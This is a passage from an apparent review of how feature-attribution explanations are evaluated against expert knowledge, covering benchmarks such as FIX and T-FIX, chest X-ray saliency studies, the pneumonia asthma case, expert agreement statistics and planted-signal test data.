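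In an invented strip of ten pixels, a surgeon has outlined the gallbladder (pixels 1–4) and the liver (pixels 5–10). A method produces two groups, pixels 1–5 and pixels 5–7. The first group shares four pixels with the gallbladder, out of five that belong to either, so its match is 0.8. The second group lies inside the liver but covers only half of it, so its match is 0.5.

| Pixels | Groups that contain them | Value of each pixel |
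|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1–5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | Both | 0.65 |
| 6–7 | 5–7 | 0.50 |
| 8–10 | None | 0 |

The values add up to 4.85, so the FIXScore is 0.485. Repeating a group that matches perfectly would not raise the score, but adding a group for the uncovered pixels would.

A method that does no work at all can do better. If it puts all ten pixels in one group, the group's match with the liver is 6/10, every pixel gets 0.6, and so does the strip. This happened with the real surgical images:

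| Dataset | Everything in one group | Random groups | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.465 | 0.108 | 0.364 (Segment Anything) |
| Chest X-rays | 0.215 | 0.043 | 0.342 (Quickshift) |
| Mass maps | 0.548 | 0.551 | 0.559 (Watershed) |
| Supernova | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.262 (clustering) |
| Politeness | 0.607 | 0.648 | 0.685 (single words) |
| Emotion | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.118 (single words) |

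(Segment Anything, Quickshift and Watershed divide images into regions.)

The score of 0.465 is a poor measure of skill because, according to the formula, it is the share of the image that the largest outlined area covers, averaged over the images. A small organ outlined perfectly adds little to the score because it has few pixels, even if it is the organ the surgeon most needs to see.

On the mass maps, random groups score about as well as any method, again because of the formula. If the groups cover the map without overlapping, their shares of void and cluster pixels average out to the share for the whole map, however the method draws them. Only purity can then change the score, and it is close to 1 nearly everywhere because clusters take up so few pixels. The chest X-rays and the supernova data are better tests, since some methods there clearly beat both simple baselines.

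The experiments by Jin and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that popular feature-based explanation methods match expert knowledge poorly. Most of the methods they tested only divide up the input, and they did not test LIME or SHAP. Two of the methods come from research on explanations. On the surgical images, Archipelago, which looks for features that a model combines, scored 0.327, while CRAFT, which maps the concepts a network has learned, scored 0.028, lower than random groups.

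A larger limitation is that the FIXScore doesn't depend on the model's prediction. A group that outlines the heart gets the same credit whether the model has predicted an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The experts have specified the units an explanation should use, but not which of those units are the true features for a given image. The bank's specialists did specify the true features, because their units already existed.

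### Criteria for explanations in words

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) adapts the benchmark to explanations that a language model writes in sentences. It drops the chest X-ray task, keeps the other five, and adds two more, predicting cardiac arrest from heart recordings and predicting sepsis from patient records. The criteria are now sentences too. For example, one criterion for sepsis is that age over 65 makes rapid progression and death more likely.

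A language model with access to the research literature drafted the criteria, and ten experts approved them. The experts could delete, add and revise criteria, but left about 90% of the draft unchanged. Starting from a draft saved them time, but people may accept listed criteria that they would never have named themselves.

To score an explanation, another language model splits it into separate claims, discards those that the data don't support, and sorts the rest by criterion. It then rates how well each claim matches the criterion it was sorted under, as completely (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). Each claim keeps its best score, and the explanation's score is the average over all claims, including the discarded ones.

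Suppose an explanation for a high risk of sepsis cites a temperature of 102°F, a fast heart rate, the patient's age of 37 and visible distress. The first two claims together meet a criterion about vital signs, so each scores 1. An age of 37 matches no criterion, and distress does not appear in the record, so both score 0. The average score across the four claims is 0.5.

This score measures precision but not recall. An explanation that gave only the temperature and heart rate would score 1, however many other warning signs it left out. That may be one reason more elaborate prompts didn't help. Asking the models to question themselves before answering lowered the average score in 36 of 42 comparisons, possibly because longer explanations contain more claims that match nothing.

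Havaldar and colleagues checked the procedure on 35 explanations. Two of the researchers reviewed each one, and on average they rated the final judgements 92% accurate. They agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts also reviewed 10 to 20 examples per dataset and mostly accepted the results, although the medical prompts needed further revision first.

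With a plain prompt, six models available in January 2026 scored 0.87–0.92 on emotion, 0.32–0.68 on cardiac arrest and 0.36–0.56 on sepsis. A model can score well even when most of its answers are wrong. On the supernova task, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.78 for explanations that cited the kind of evidence astronomers use, but it classified only 8% of the objects correctly, about the same as guessing among 14 equally common classes. T-FIX also doesn't test whether a model's answer depended on the evidence it cited, so it measures plausibility rather than fidelity.

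### Annotations made for another purpose

Writing new criteria takes time, so many researchers reuse existing annotations. ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, comes with 984 boxes that show where diseases are. According to *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026), a program extracted the disease labels from written reports, and one radiologist then saw the label and drew a box.

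The radiologist therefore marked the location of the finding, which even for an expert can differ from the evidence used to recognise it. For example, radiologists often recognise an enlarged heart by comparing its width with the width of the chest, but a box around the heart leaves out the edges of the ribcage. An explanation that also highlighted those edges would score lower, even though they are part of the evidence.

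Highlighted text has a similar problem. ERASER, a benchmark from 2019, collects datasets in which people marked the passages that support a label. Suppose a film review begins with "tedious" and ends with "a waste of two hours", and the annotator marks only the opening because one reason is enough. If a model relied on the ending instead, a correct explanation would score zero, as with the OR rule. The annotators also need not be experts, and Jin and colleagues object that benchmarks such as ERASER don't necessarily reflect expert knowledge in practical fields.

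### Radiologists as a benchmark

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), the best-known study of this kind, compared seven methods that produce saliency maps, which are heat maps of the areas that influenced a prediction. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines of the diseases, and three others outlined them separately as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM, which combines a network's late-layer features according to their effect on the output, generally came closest to the reference outlines. All seven methods did significantly worse than the benchmark radiologists, and Grad-CAM fell furthest behind them on small or irregularly shaped areas. Saporta and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models or the saliency methods caused the gap.

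The gap remains in newer work. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) checked whether the brightest point of each Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline for 520 findings from the same benchmark. It did in 58% of cases for a convolutional network and 38% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. The figure for the benchmark radiologists was 89%.

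For the convolutional network, the same study partly answers the question of blame. This network averages its last layer over a grid of 10 × 10 locations and then adds up the weighted results. The underlying map therefore satisfies

sum of the map = 100 · (score for the disease − constant)

so it is an exact breakdown of the score by location, and Grad-CAM shows its positive part. If the brightest point is in the wrong place, the network's last layer really did have its strongest evidence there. However, each location in that layer combines information from a wide area of the X-ray, so the breakdown is not exact for individual pixels.

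Qiu tested how much a good score depends on the location a map highlights. Qiu drew a box around the brightest part of the map, moved the box elsewhere without changing its size, and scored it again. On ChestX-ray14, with a lenient measure of overlap, Grad-CAM's boxes averaged 0.55 and the moved boxes 0.41. For enlarged hearts, boxes from a closely related method passed every time, even when fixed in one position. Grad-CAM's boxes scored reliably higher than the moved boxes on only three of the other seven findings, or four with a different measure of overlap. On Saporta and colleagues' images, Grad-CAM's average was slightly below that of the moved boxes.

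The radiologists' own outlines passed this test on four to seven of the seven or eight findings that Qiu could use. The range is wide partly because the benchmark group of radiologists typically drew areas only 68% as large as the reference group's, even though both groups had the same instructions. An explanation may therefore fall just outside one expert's outline but inside another's.

Matching the outlines more closely can also make an explanation less accurate about the model. Qiu multiplied the classifier's map by a second map from a network that had never seen a disease label. This map shows how unusual each patch looks compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. The combination raised the average from 0.55 to 0.61, but of the three kinds of map Qiu tested, it was the least faithful to how the classifier responded when patches were covered, unsurprisingly, since half of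 its information came from the other network. *Saliency-Bench* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of images, measures both alignment and faithfulness, so a tester could notice such a trade-off.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a prediction is more likely to be right when its map looks sensible. They divided the share of the map's total that fell on the chest by the share of the image occupied by the chest. A map with 80% of its total on a chest that fills half the image would score 1.6. For the convolutional network, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three sites for both correct and false alarms.

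Their measure is coarse, because it doesn't check whether the map highlights the right part of the chest. A doctor might make the same sort of check at a glance, but it predicted errors poorly. It scored 0.48 for distinguishing correct alarms from false ones at the hospital that supplied the training data, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. Guessing would score 0.5. The network's own confidence scored between 0.61 and 0.69. Adding the map to a detector based on confidence made almost no difference at the training hospital and slightly worsened the detector in Hanoi.

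## Is expert knowledge a valid standard for a model's explanation?

The main objection to expert-based standards is that experts identify the features that should determine a case's label, while a feature-based explanation is meant to show which features determined the model's output. An explanation that differs from the experts' list may therefore have correctly exposed a flaw in the model, and one that matches the list may be hiding a flaw.

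The objection would fail if a tester knew that the model used the same reasoning as the experts, because the experts' list would then describe the model's reasoning too. But a tester who already knew this would have little need for the explanation.

### Two ways to agree and two ways to disagree

Suppose doctors say that a history of asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and an explanation shows whether asthma raised or lowered a model's estimate of the risk. The model may or may not follow the doctors, and the explanation may be faithful or may reverse the direction:

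| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model treats asthma as raising the risk | "Raises": agrees with the doctors | "Lowers": disagrees |
| Model treats asthma as lowering the risk | "Lowers": disagrees | "Raises": agrees |

If explanations are scored by their agreement with experts, a faithful explanation of a sound model gets the highest score, but so does a misleading explanation that hides the danger in a dangerous model. A score of zero can likewise mean either that the explanation misrepresents a sound model or that it correctly reveals a dangerous one. The worst of these errors is giving the highest score to the dangerous model, because nobody then has a reason to investigate further.

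A short calculation shows when the score ranks explanation methods correctly. Let *p* be the share of features for which the model has the direction that experts expect, and *q* the share for which the explanation gives the model's direction correctly. If the two kinds of error are independent, the expected agreement with the experts is

*A* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Raising *q* by 0.1 changes *A* by 0.1·(2*p* − 1). A more faithful explanation therefore scores higher only if the model agrees with the experts on more than half of the features:

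| Model agrees with experts on | Score of a 90% faithful explanation | Score of a 60% faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of features | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 50% of features | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% of features | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Agreement by chance is common here because there are only two directions. With a list of five features out of 40, an unfaithful explanation would rarely match the experts by luck, but a faithful explanation of a flawed model would still score badly.

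*Evaluating Explanatory Capabilities of Machine Learning Models in Medical Diagnostics* (2024) shows how much the model can contribute to low agreement between explanations and experts. It compares experts' ratings of features in cancer patients' records with clinical guidelines and with explanations of two models. The experts' ratings were close to the guidelines, with a similarity of 0.82. For a decision tree, the similarity between the ratings and the explanations was only 0.26 to 0.34 across four explanation methods. For boosted trees, SHAP's similarity to the ratings was 0.58, up from 0.33 for the decision tree. The decision tree used few features and left out some that the experts valued, such as histological type. A tester who had tried only the decision tree might have blamed the explanation methods for the low similarity.

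*Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations in medicine, therefore recommends measuring plausibility and fidelity separately.

### The model that treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One system learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes this case and reuses one of the project's datasets, which has 14,199 patients and 46 features.

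The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatic patients and 11% of the others would die with ordinary care, and that intensive care reduces the first figure to 6%. The data then show a death rate of 6% for asthmatic patients and 11% for the others, so a model correctly learns that asthma predicts survival. If a hospital used this model to decide whom to send home, asthmatic patients would lose the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

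The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They assumed that the networks had learned to associate asthma with lower risk, and they couldn't tell what else might be wrong. They chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same pattern but was easy to correct.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. As with the additive models described earlier, its terms explain it faithfully by construction. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. Measured against medical opinion, this term would score zero, although it was probably the most useful thing anyone could learn about the model.

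The curves also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues again suspected that these patients had received earlier and more aggressive care, but they recommended investigating before changing the model.

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the researchers asked the doctors about the asthma rule at a project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the rule was probably a true pattern in the data. Their answer on whether asthma raises or lowers risk would therefore depend on whether a tester asked what makes pneumonia dangerous or what predicts survival in these records.

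The right answer depends on how people will use the model. An insurer estimating how many patients will die should count asthma as lowering the risk, as Caruana points out, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not. Test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because the test data contain the same pattern. Learning the pattern even improves a model's test score, as Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*.

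The doctors could explain the rule because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatic patients, but none of the 46 columns records treatment. An expert with information that the model lacks may name features that no faithful explanation of the model could include.

Conversely, a column can contain information that an expert wouldn't look for. Most patients in the table have a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, which means nobody measured it or staff assumed it was normal. The model lowers its predicted risk for these patients, probably because doctors seldom order the test for someone who looks healthy. A doctor rating the columns might dismiss a zero as a missing value, but it helps predict survival.

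Experts' categories can also be too coarse. In the original project, doctors had divided every continuous measurement into clinically meaningful ranges, including ten for age. When Caruana and colleagues trained their model on these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUROC fell by about 0.01, which was most of its lead over logistic regression.

Not every pattern that surprises an expert is real, though. The predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in activity or health insurance. The second might reflect how doctors treat very old patients, or it might be an artefact of the model. They propose training on another sample to see whether the second jump persists, which would be better evidence than an expert's opinion.

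### How well do experts agree with each other?

Experts sometimes agree closely on which features matter. *TabAgent* (2026) trains small classifiers to replace a language-model agent in steps such as shortlisting. For each application, experts ranked 15 to 25 features by importance for shortlisting. Their Kendall's *W*, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings, was 0.76.

The same experts also marked useful features that they would not have listed unprompted, and several of them independently marked some of the same ones. If the researchers had asked for a list from memory, an explanation that correctly named these features would have received a lower score.

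Agreement was much lower in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026). Four clinicians each compared 50 pairs of explanations, one from a new method and one from Integrated Gradients. Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters, was 0.04 when judging which explanation had the better clinical concepts, 0.18 when judging which was more actionable and −0.06 when judging which was more faithful. On faithfulness, one clinician called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another called none a tie.

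The pooled results look much clearer. On clinical concepts, the clinicians preferred the new method in 134 of 200 judgements and Integrated Gradients in 40. At these rates, two clinicians choosing independently would agree 51% of the time, and a kappa of 0.04 corresponds to 53% agreement. The pooled preferences are reasonable evidence of which method these clinicians liked better but almost no evidence of which explanation was better for a particular patient, and a standard for single rows needs the latter.

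The same answers can look consistent or inconsistent depending on the statistic. For doctors judging explanations of polyp detection, *Visual explanations for polyp detection* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.794, which it calls fair, and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.049, which it calls poor. Kappa treats answers of 4 and 5 as a complete disagreement, while the intraclass correlation takes the size of the difference into account. One version of the intraclass correlation measures the reliability of the panel's average rating, and this reliability rises with the number of raters. In that version, a value of 0.79 with ten raters would require a reliability of only 0.28 for each rater.

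Some procedures hide disagreement altogether. In *Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors*, three specialists reviewed the ten highest-ranked risk factors for each patient. A factor passed if at least two of them found it plausible. If each specialist accepted 80% of the factors at random, at least two would accept

0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.90

or 90% of them, even though their agreement was no better than chance. The researchers calculated kappa before pooling the answers, which can reveal this problem.

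A coarse scale has a similar effect. *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification* asked nine laboratory staff whether explanations for 18 images matched their own reasoning, and reports 96.9% agreement, counting "somewhat agree" as agreement. The reported figures imply five rejections in 162 answers, but three were for the same image, so a third of the staff rejected that explanation. The staff also saw each explanation before giving their own view, which makes it easier to agree.

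### Do experts know their own reasons?

People may justify a decision with features that did not lead them to it. Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) point out in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* that surveys of doctors usually assume doctors can describe their own decisions accurately. To test this assumption, they had 35 British general practitioners rate 130 imaginary patients who might need cholesterol-lowering drugs. From these ratings they estimated how much each of 13 pieces of information affected each doctor's decisions, so they could compare these estimates with the policies the doctors stated.

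Researchers could run the same check on experts who annotate a table. If the features the experts name differ from the ones that change their decisions, the standard describes neither the model nor the experts' actual judgement.

Even the features that drive experts' decisions may not be the most predictive ones. In *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, nurses varied widely in how they weighted patients' vital signs. Their judgements of written cases gave too little weight to consciousness, breathing rate and systolic blood pressure, and too much to heart rate and temperature, compared with the weights that best predicted risk. A model that used the most predictive weights would therefore look wrong if it were judged against the nurses' weights.

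Experts also weigh features differently depending on the question. According to *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Irish general practitioners relied more on biomedical signs when judging how severe a patient's back pain was, and more on motivation and self-esteem when judging the risk of future disability. Experts therefore need to judge the same outcome that the model predicts.

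### Is the evidence people highlight enough for the model?

If people highlight the evidence that matters, a model should be able to reach its prediction from the highlighted words alone. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested this on six text datasets. Let *p*(all) be the model's probability for its prediction when it has the full text, *p*(marked) the probability with only the highlighted words, and *p*(rest) the probability with only the other words. Then

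sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(all) − *p*(marked))

comprehensiveness = max(0, *p*(all) − *p*(rest))

Both range from 0 to 1, and ideal highlights would score high on both. The human highlights often did not, for several reasons:

- **Missing context.** For a claim about an album's release year, the annotator left out the album's title. Sufficiency was 0.005.
- **Redundant evidence.** An abusive comment contained two insults, and the annotator marked one. Sufficiency was 1.0 but comprehensiveness only 0.001, because the other insult was enough for the model.
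- **A gap in the model.** Annotators marked "sits" and "laying" as the contradiction between two sentences. This is enough for a person, but sufficiency was 0.002 because the model had not learned the distinction.
- **A biased default.** For a harmless comment, the annotator correctly marked nothing. Sufficiency was 0.971, because the model predicts "no attack" even from an empty text.

Carton and colleagues correct for the last problem by rescaling sufficiency so that an empty highlight scores 0, which changes the score of 0.971 to 0.

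The most accurate model, the language model RoBERTa, had lower sufficiency than logistic regression or a random forest on five of the six datasets. However, low sufficiency did not always mean the highlights were bad evidence. On a reading-comprehension dataset, RoBERTa's sufficiency was 0.85, yet it answered more questions correctly from the highlighted sentences than from the full text, so the highlights often changed its output for the better.

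A model trained on full texts may handle isolated words badly, so testing it on highlights alone can underestimate their sufficiency. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) warns that retraining the model on highlights overestimates it.

In more recent results, the answer depends strongly on the model. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) compared four language models of similar size on six datasets. BERT was generally more confident with the full text than with the highlights alone, while the reverse was true of ModernBERT. Both models saw the same highlights, so the difference came from how each responded to the missing words. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency mainly measures the effect of the words left out. Sufficiency did not predict whether a model would improve when trained to attend to the highlights.

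For some tasks, the explanations people write aren't meant to be sufficient on their own. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020), models answering common-sense questions were 5–12% more accurate with both the question and a person's written explanation than with the explanation alone. The difference was only 1% on a dataset whose annotators were told to write self-contained explanations. Whether human evidence is sufficient therefore depends partly on what researchers ask annotators for.

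### What expert judgement is good for

Experts can still find faulty models. Almost any doctor would have questioned the asthma rule, and the sanctions specialists' ratings drew attention to models that seemed to rely on an irrelevant feature. Expert review works best if the tester has separate evidence that the explanation is faithful. Otherwise, developers may try to fix a model that isn't faulty.

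Experts can also help repair the model. Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing the asthma term from the trained model or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. They say that deleting the asthma column before training would not solve the problem, because a new model could probably recover some of the pattern from related columns such as wheezing.

Experts sometimes recognise faulty explanations too. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that train two networks together, one to select the important features and one to predict the label from them. The first network can encode the label in its choice of features. One such method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel. A network trained separately, without learning this encoding, got only 11% right from the same pixels.

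Jethani and colleagues then asked two radiologists to rank four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the parts each method selected gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. The method designed to prevent cheating had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the separately trained network was also most accurate with its selections. The radiologists ranked the other three methods in the opposite order from the network's accuracy, but that accuracy was only 52–54%, close to guessing, so the network's order means little.

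For most real tabular data, expert knowledge is also the only available standard for judging whether a model should use a feature. Changing the inputs can show only which features the model does use. For images and signals, experts may even be needed to say what counts as a feature, as in the FIX benchmark.

An explanation's agreement with expert knowledge may also predict whether experts will accept it. Acceptance matters if people won't use a tool they find implausible, but experts can accept an explanation without benefiting from it.

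### Did explanations help fraud analysts?

In two studies, the same three professional fraud analysts reviewed real transactions from an online retailer. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, first showed them only the transaction data, then added the model's risk score, and finally explanations with the six highest-scoring features. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions and added two controls, one with random features in the explanations and one with irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

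| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per decision, 2021 | Revenue lost, 2024 | Seconds per decision, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | – | – | 9.0% | 56.3 |
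| With irrelevant features | – | – | 9.7% | 62.2 |

(TreeInterpreter is an explanation method for tree-based models.)

In 2021, the analysts were more accurate with explanations than with the score alone, but less accurate than with the data alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues say the earlier study found a significant gain from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues report that the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

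Half of the transactions in the first study were fraudulent. The second used the real fraud rate among reviewed transactions, about 15%, and let analysts refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague. At that rate, approving every transaction would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, with a heavy penalty for approving a fraudulent transaction.

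Lost revenue did not differ significantly between any explanation and the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 16 and 14 seconds per decision. Yet the analysts said they were sure of their decisions over ten percentage points more often with explanations than with the score alone. Random and irrelevant features made them less confident than real explanations did, so they could evidently tell a sensible list of features from a senseless one, but their decisions were not measurably better with the real explanations.

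Explanations may also influence how much experts agree. In the first study, the analysts' agreement (kappa) was 0.41 with only the data, −0.02 with the score and 0.53 with LIME, which showed the same feature in 90% of its explanations. If this repetition led the analysts to the same decisions, their agreement would not independently support the explanations. The evidence is limited, because the reported percentages suggest that the three analysts had only 10 to 13 transactions in common in each condition.

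The order of the conditions limits the second study. SHAP came first among the explanations and the two controls came last, so the analysts may have become faster by learning to ignore unhelpful explanations. Neither study tested whether the explanations were faithful or compared them with features the analysts had named beforehand, so the explanations might have been wrong about the model, or right but of little use for the decision. In interviews, the analysts asked to see how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and for a screen that used the explanations to direct them to the relevant details.

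## Can the choice between known structure and expert knowledge be avoided?

Testers usually have to generate the data themselves if they want an exact list of true features. With real data, they usually have to ask experts, whose answers may not describe the model. Some researchers try to avoid this choice by planting a known signal in real or realistic data. Others test whether an explanation helps to predict what the model will do, which doesn't require a list of true features.

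### Planting a signal in real data

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) start with a real dataset, weaken the link between its features and its labels, and then insert a new signal that predicts the labels. They call the result semi-natural. They tested the procedure on images and text, but it also works on tabular data.

For the lender's table, the tester would keep each applicant's label with probability *r*, between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise switch it. The tester would then add a branch code that is 1 if the new label is "high risk" and 0 if it isn't. Without the branch code, even a model that predicted every original label correctly would match only a share *r* of the new labels, so any model that does better must use the code. This solves the problem of the copied column, because no combination of the original columns can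 replace the planted one.

Luck is a concern only with small test sets. With *r* = 0.5, a model that ignores the code has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 rows right, but less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting at least 150 of 200 right.

The value of *r* also limits how much of the model's accuracy the original columns can account for. Suppose a model is always right, while guessing would be right half the time. If the planted feature comes first, it raises accuracy by 0.5. If it comes last, it raises accuracy by at least 1 − *r*. The average of these, divided by the total gain of 0.5, is the planted feature's smallest possible Shapley share, 1.5 − *r*:

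| Labels kept (*r*) | Highest accuracy without the planted feature | Smallest share for the planted feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

As in *XAI-TRIS*, every place where a signal could appear counts as a true feature, because a model may use a signal's absence. Zhou and colleagues also checked an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background was supposed to be the only true feature. A model trained on it did well with the background alone, but also with the animal alone.

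### What the planted signals revealed

For the image tests, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell similar bird species apart, with *r* = 0.5. They altered part of each positive image by adding a watermark or noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so these networks must have relied on the alterations.

SHAP did best of the five explanation methods. On average, it gave 69% of its total score to the altered region, which covered 40% of the image. A random explanation would have given that region 40%, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to a perfect score. It did better on more visible alterations, but people most need help finding the ones they can't see. The methods also tended to detect a watermark's presence better than its absence.

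The expected score of 100% may be too strict for some alterations. A network can recognise a brightened region more reliably by comparing it with its surroundings, because some photographs are bright all over. The surroundings would then be a suppressor variable, like sex in the medical example, and a faithful explanation could assign them some importance. Adding a fixed amount to an existing column, such as income, would create the same problem, which a separate branch code avoids.

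In the text tests, Zhou and colleagues changed every article in beer reviews to "the" if the review had one label and to "a" if it had the other. The networks were over 97% accurate and used attention, a set of weights that determines how much each word contributes when the network combines them. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. However, each word's representation contained information from the rest of the review, so attention to a neighbouring word could still have drawn on information about the article.

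In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label. When the predictive half was the second, the uninformative articles received slightly more attention on average (12.6%) than the informative ones (12.0%). Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. They did almost perfectly on the simpler task, but in the harder version they often selected uninformative articles too.

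Before explaining a real model, Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", which means training another model that has to use a known feature and checking that the explanation method finds it. This is useful for ruling out methods, but a method that passes may still fail on the real model. With *r* = 0.5, the original features no longer predict anything, and the planted signal is usually simpler than the patterns in real data. Zhou and colleagues call their signals "artifact" features and suggest using generative models to create more realistic ones.

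### Imitating the behaviour of real features

In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025) generated new rows that resemble real ones. They used 7.6 million records of European flights, with the delay at take-off as the target. They divided the records into six clusters, picked 300 rows from each and made 100 altered copies of each selected row, producing 180,000 artificial flights. They added random changes that average zero to the continuous columns, left the categorical columns unchanged and drew each flight's delay at random from its cluster's range.

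The continuous columns kept roughly their original distributions. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, they differed from the real ones by about 0.10 on average. But this measure compares one column at a time, so it doesn't show whether the relationships between columns were preserved.

The artificial delays are random within each cluster, so a column can help predict a delay only by showing which cluster the flight belongs to. Several combinations of columns may do this equally well, and the delays don't come from a rule that specifies the true features.

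Islam and colleagues therefore take their reference scores from a second model, AddCBR (additive case-based reasoning). They train boosted trees on the artificial flights and use the trees' importance values as weights. AddCBR predicts a delay by averaging the three most similar flights, then divides the prediction among the features:

score of feature *j* = prediction · *xⱼwⱼ* / Σ *xₖwₖ*

where *xⱼ* is the feature's value and *wⱼ* is its weight. Suppose the predicted delay is 12 minutes, and two features have values of 30 and 10 minutes and weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 12 and 6, so the features get 8 and 4 minutes of the delay. If the table recorded the second feature in seconds, the same formula would give them 0.4 and 11.6 minutes. Also, if all the values and weights are positive, no feature can ever reduce the delay.

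To validate AddCBR, the researchers multiplied features by factors of two to six and measured the change in the boosted trees' prediction. AddCBR's top five features changed it by 27.0% on average and its bottom five by 15.7%. The paper reports these same two figures for each of the six clusters, which would be surprising if the researchers had calculated them separately. The comparison is also circular, because AddCBR is itself an explanation method. The procedure makes the rows more realistic, but the true features remain unknown.

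### A table labelled by an expert model

In the Car Evaluation table, the labelling rule and the expert knowledge are the same thing. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Car Evaluation* page, the labels come from a decision model built to demonstrate DEX, a system for making decisions with expert rules. The table's six columns are buying price, maintenance price, number of doors, number of people the car can carry, boot size and safety. Its 1,728 rows cover every combination of values once.

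Bohanec (1997), who created the dataset, provides the complete rules. They combine the two prices into an overall price, and doors, people and boot size into comfort. Comfort and safety determine the technical quality, and the last step is:

| Technical quality | Very high price | High price | Medium price | Low price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
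| Satisfactory | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Good | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Good |
| Very good | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Very good | Very good |

A car with medium prices, four doors, room for four people, a big boot and high safety has very good comfort and technical quality, so it is rated very good. Changing only the number of doors never alters this rating, but changing any of the other five features can. The true features for this row are therefore every column except doors.

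Other rows have no single answer. A car is always unacceptable if it carries only two people or has low safety. For the 192 cars with both faults, the true features depend on how importance is defined, as with the OR rule, even though the rule and the experts agree.

Grouping the columns can help. In *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?*, Patil and Främling (2023) explain a model of this table using the expert model's intermediate concepts, such as price and comfort. They measure a group's importance as the range of the output when only that group changes, divided by the range when everything changes. Applied to the rules themselves, this measure gives technical quality an importance of 1 for a low-priced car with both faults, while the number of people and safety each get 0 when changed separately. Patil and Främling call the original rules unknown,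 but Bohanec lists them all, so they could have checked their explanations against that list.

A trained model may also leave out some of the experts' features. Counting through the rules shows that a model could label 1,662 of the 1,728 rows (96.2%) correctly without using doors, but at most 77.2% without using safety. A model with 95% accuracy must therefore use safety but need not use doors, so an explanation that leaves doors out could be right.

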